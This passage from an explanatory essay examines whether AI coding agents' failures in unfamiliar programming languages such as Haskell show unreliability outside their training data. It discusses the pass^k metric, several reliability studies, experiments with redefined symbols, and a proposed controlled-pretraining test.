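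Failure in Haskell isn't direct evidence about new situations either, so Gonzalez has to assume that an agent that is unreliable in a language from its training data will be even less reliable outside that data. This is plausible but may not always be true. An agent may do better in a new language with few rules and a complete manual than in a familiar one with a huge library that it has only partly memorized.

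### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

Since Gonzalez accepts that agents sometimes succeed in Haskell, testing her claim requires a measure that penalises occasional failure. Pass@k does the opposite, because one success in $k$ tries is enough. A stricter measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ answers pass. If $c$ of $n$ answers passed,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

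Two agents can have the same pass@1 of 90% in Haskell but differ in how consistently they solve the same problem. If one has a 90% chance of passing on every problem, it passes four times in a row only about 66% of the time. If the other always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth, it passes four times in a row on 90% of the problems. Users of the second agent can also learn which problems not to give it.

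*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 18 recent models. The exam has 136 groups of four very similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, a total of 16 right answers, averaged only 86%.

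That is still much better than if mistakes were spread evenly. With an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, a model would get all 16 right in only 61% of groups. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to be right four times out of four, so nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

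When the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four questions, they missed only one question in 61% to 85% of cases. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model that lacked the underlying ability would tend to fail several. An agent that fails one Haskell task may therefore succeed at very similar ones, and an agent that succeeds once may fail when a detail changes.

More reasoning also made answers much more consistent. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave at least one right answer in 94% of groups but had only an 8% chance of getting all 16 right. At high effort, that chance rose to 45%. GPT-5 might have been much more consistent in Haskell if Lang and colleagues had let it reason.

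None of these figures measures how reliably the models write programs. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and gave the models no tools. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on groups with no images.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents that did have tools. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. Accuracy improved substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time.

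Their consistency score for a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. But an agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a high score is good only if the agent is also accurate. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

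Slow progress in the past doesn't mean reliability will keep lagging. On Humanity's First Exam, the chance of 16 right answers rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether other changes are like a change of language

Gonzalez's conclusion covers every way a task can differ from the training data, and the programming language is only one of them. Others include strangely worded requests and tools that keep breaking. Failure in Haskell is a warning about these other differences if handling them all takes the same general ability, but it may show very little about them if they require separate skills.

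A direct test would check whether agents that cope well with a change of programming language also cope well with other changes. Kelly and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues did not test programming languages, and the language experiments by Ivanova, Wu, Endoh and their colleagues did not include other changes of this kind. None of this work therefore tests the link that Gonzalez's general conclusion depends on. The strong correlation between scores in esoteric languages and scores on Terminal-Bench suggests such a link, but those scores come from different tasks, not from changes to the same task.

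Reliability may not be a single ability. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. Most models handled failing tools and new formats almost perfectly, but many did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. Of these changes, new formats are probably the most like a new programming language, because the notation changes while the task stays the same, but a renamed field is much easier to handle than Haskell's type system.

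### A test that could separate the explanations

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran part of the test needed to settle this dispute. They gave 11 models the formal rules of a tiny version of C and asked them to predict the final values of a program's variables. One set of rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtract. Another replaced the symbols with letters from an ancient alphabet that models have rarely seen. Multiple-choice questions confirmed that most of the models understood the rules themselves.

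These are the scores of four models on short programs, under the more detailed of two sets of rules:

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

QwQ could evidently follow rules for unfamiliar symbols, but it reverted to the usual meanings of familiar ones, which is a clear case of interference. Haskell could cause similar errors. For example, `return` ends a function in Python but not in Haskell.

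Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such trouble with short programs, but on very long, randomly generated ones it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. Following a long program takes many steps, so Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. Models only had to judge whether a program would run or break a rule, and name the rule. The open models they tested still did especially badly when the symbols changed, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. These tests measure models without tools, though, and an agent could write a short interpreter for the new rules and run the program.

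Neither experiment varied how much of a language was in the models' training data. To run the invented-language experiment that Sharma and Chopra propose, researchers could create two languages of similar complexity and train two copies of a model, each on plenty of one language and none of the other. If each copy did better in the language it was trained on, exposure would be the cause, because a difference in difficulty would favour the same language for both copies. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) uses this kind of control. Every model gets 70% of its training data from the same Python collection, and only the make-up of the other 30% varies.

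The test would need some other features to separate the explanations:

- Agents should attempt the same problems in Python and in both invented languages, with the same tools and limits.
- Some agents should get a manual and others should not. Each language should also have a large library, as Haskell does.
- One version of each language should use new symbols, and another should give familiar symbols new meanings.
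- When a program doesn't compile, a person should fix only the errors that stop it from compiling, and then run the tests. This would reveal whether the algorithm was right.
- Some agents should work without Python, to show how much of their success depends on generating code from it.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main cause of failure | What the test should find |
|---|---|
| Missing facts | A manual closes most of the gap with Python, and programs usually pass once someone fixes the compile errors |
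| Interference | Familiar symbols with new meanings cause many more failures than new symbols, even with a manual |
| A harder language | The gap remains even for the copy that saw plenty of the language |
| Skill that doesn't carry over | The gap remains with a manual, and many algorithms are wrong, but the copy that saw plenty of the language does well |

To measure reliability, researchers would have to run agents on every problem many times, including versions with changed details. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents comes from how particular agents handle particular tasks. The same analysis could distinguish an agent that is weak throughout a language from one that fails only the same few problems every time. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, researchers would need about 300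 successes in a row.

Researchers would also need to publish the results for each problem. Sharma and Chopra plan to test models on private, newly created languages, which should largely prevent contamination. But they intend to release only overall scores and types of error, so that developers can't train for the test. Outsiders then couldn't check whether a model solved the same problems each time.

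The full test requires control over pre-training, so only large developers could run it on a leading model. A simpler test would be to invent a language after a model's release, give the agent the manual, and see whether it works reliably in a language it has never seen. This would test Gonzalez's conclusion much more directly than Haskell does, but it would not explain why agents do worse in Haskell.
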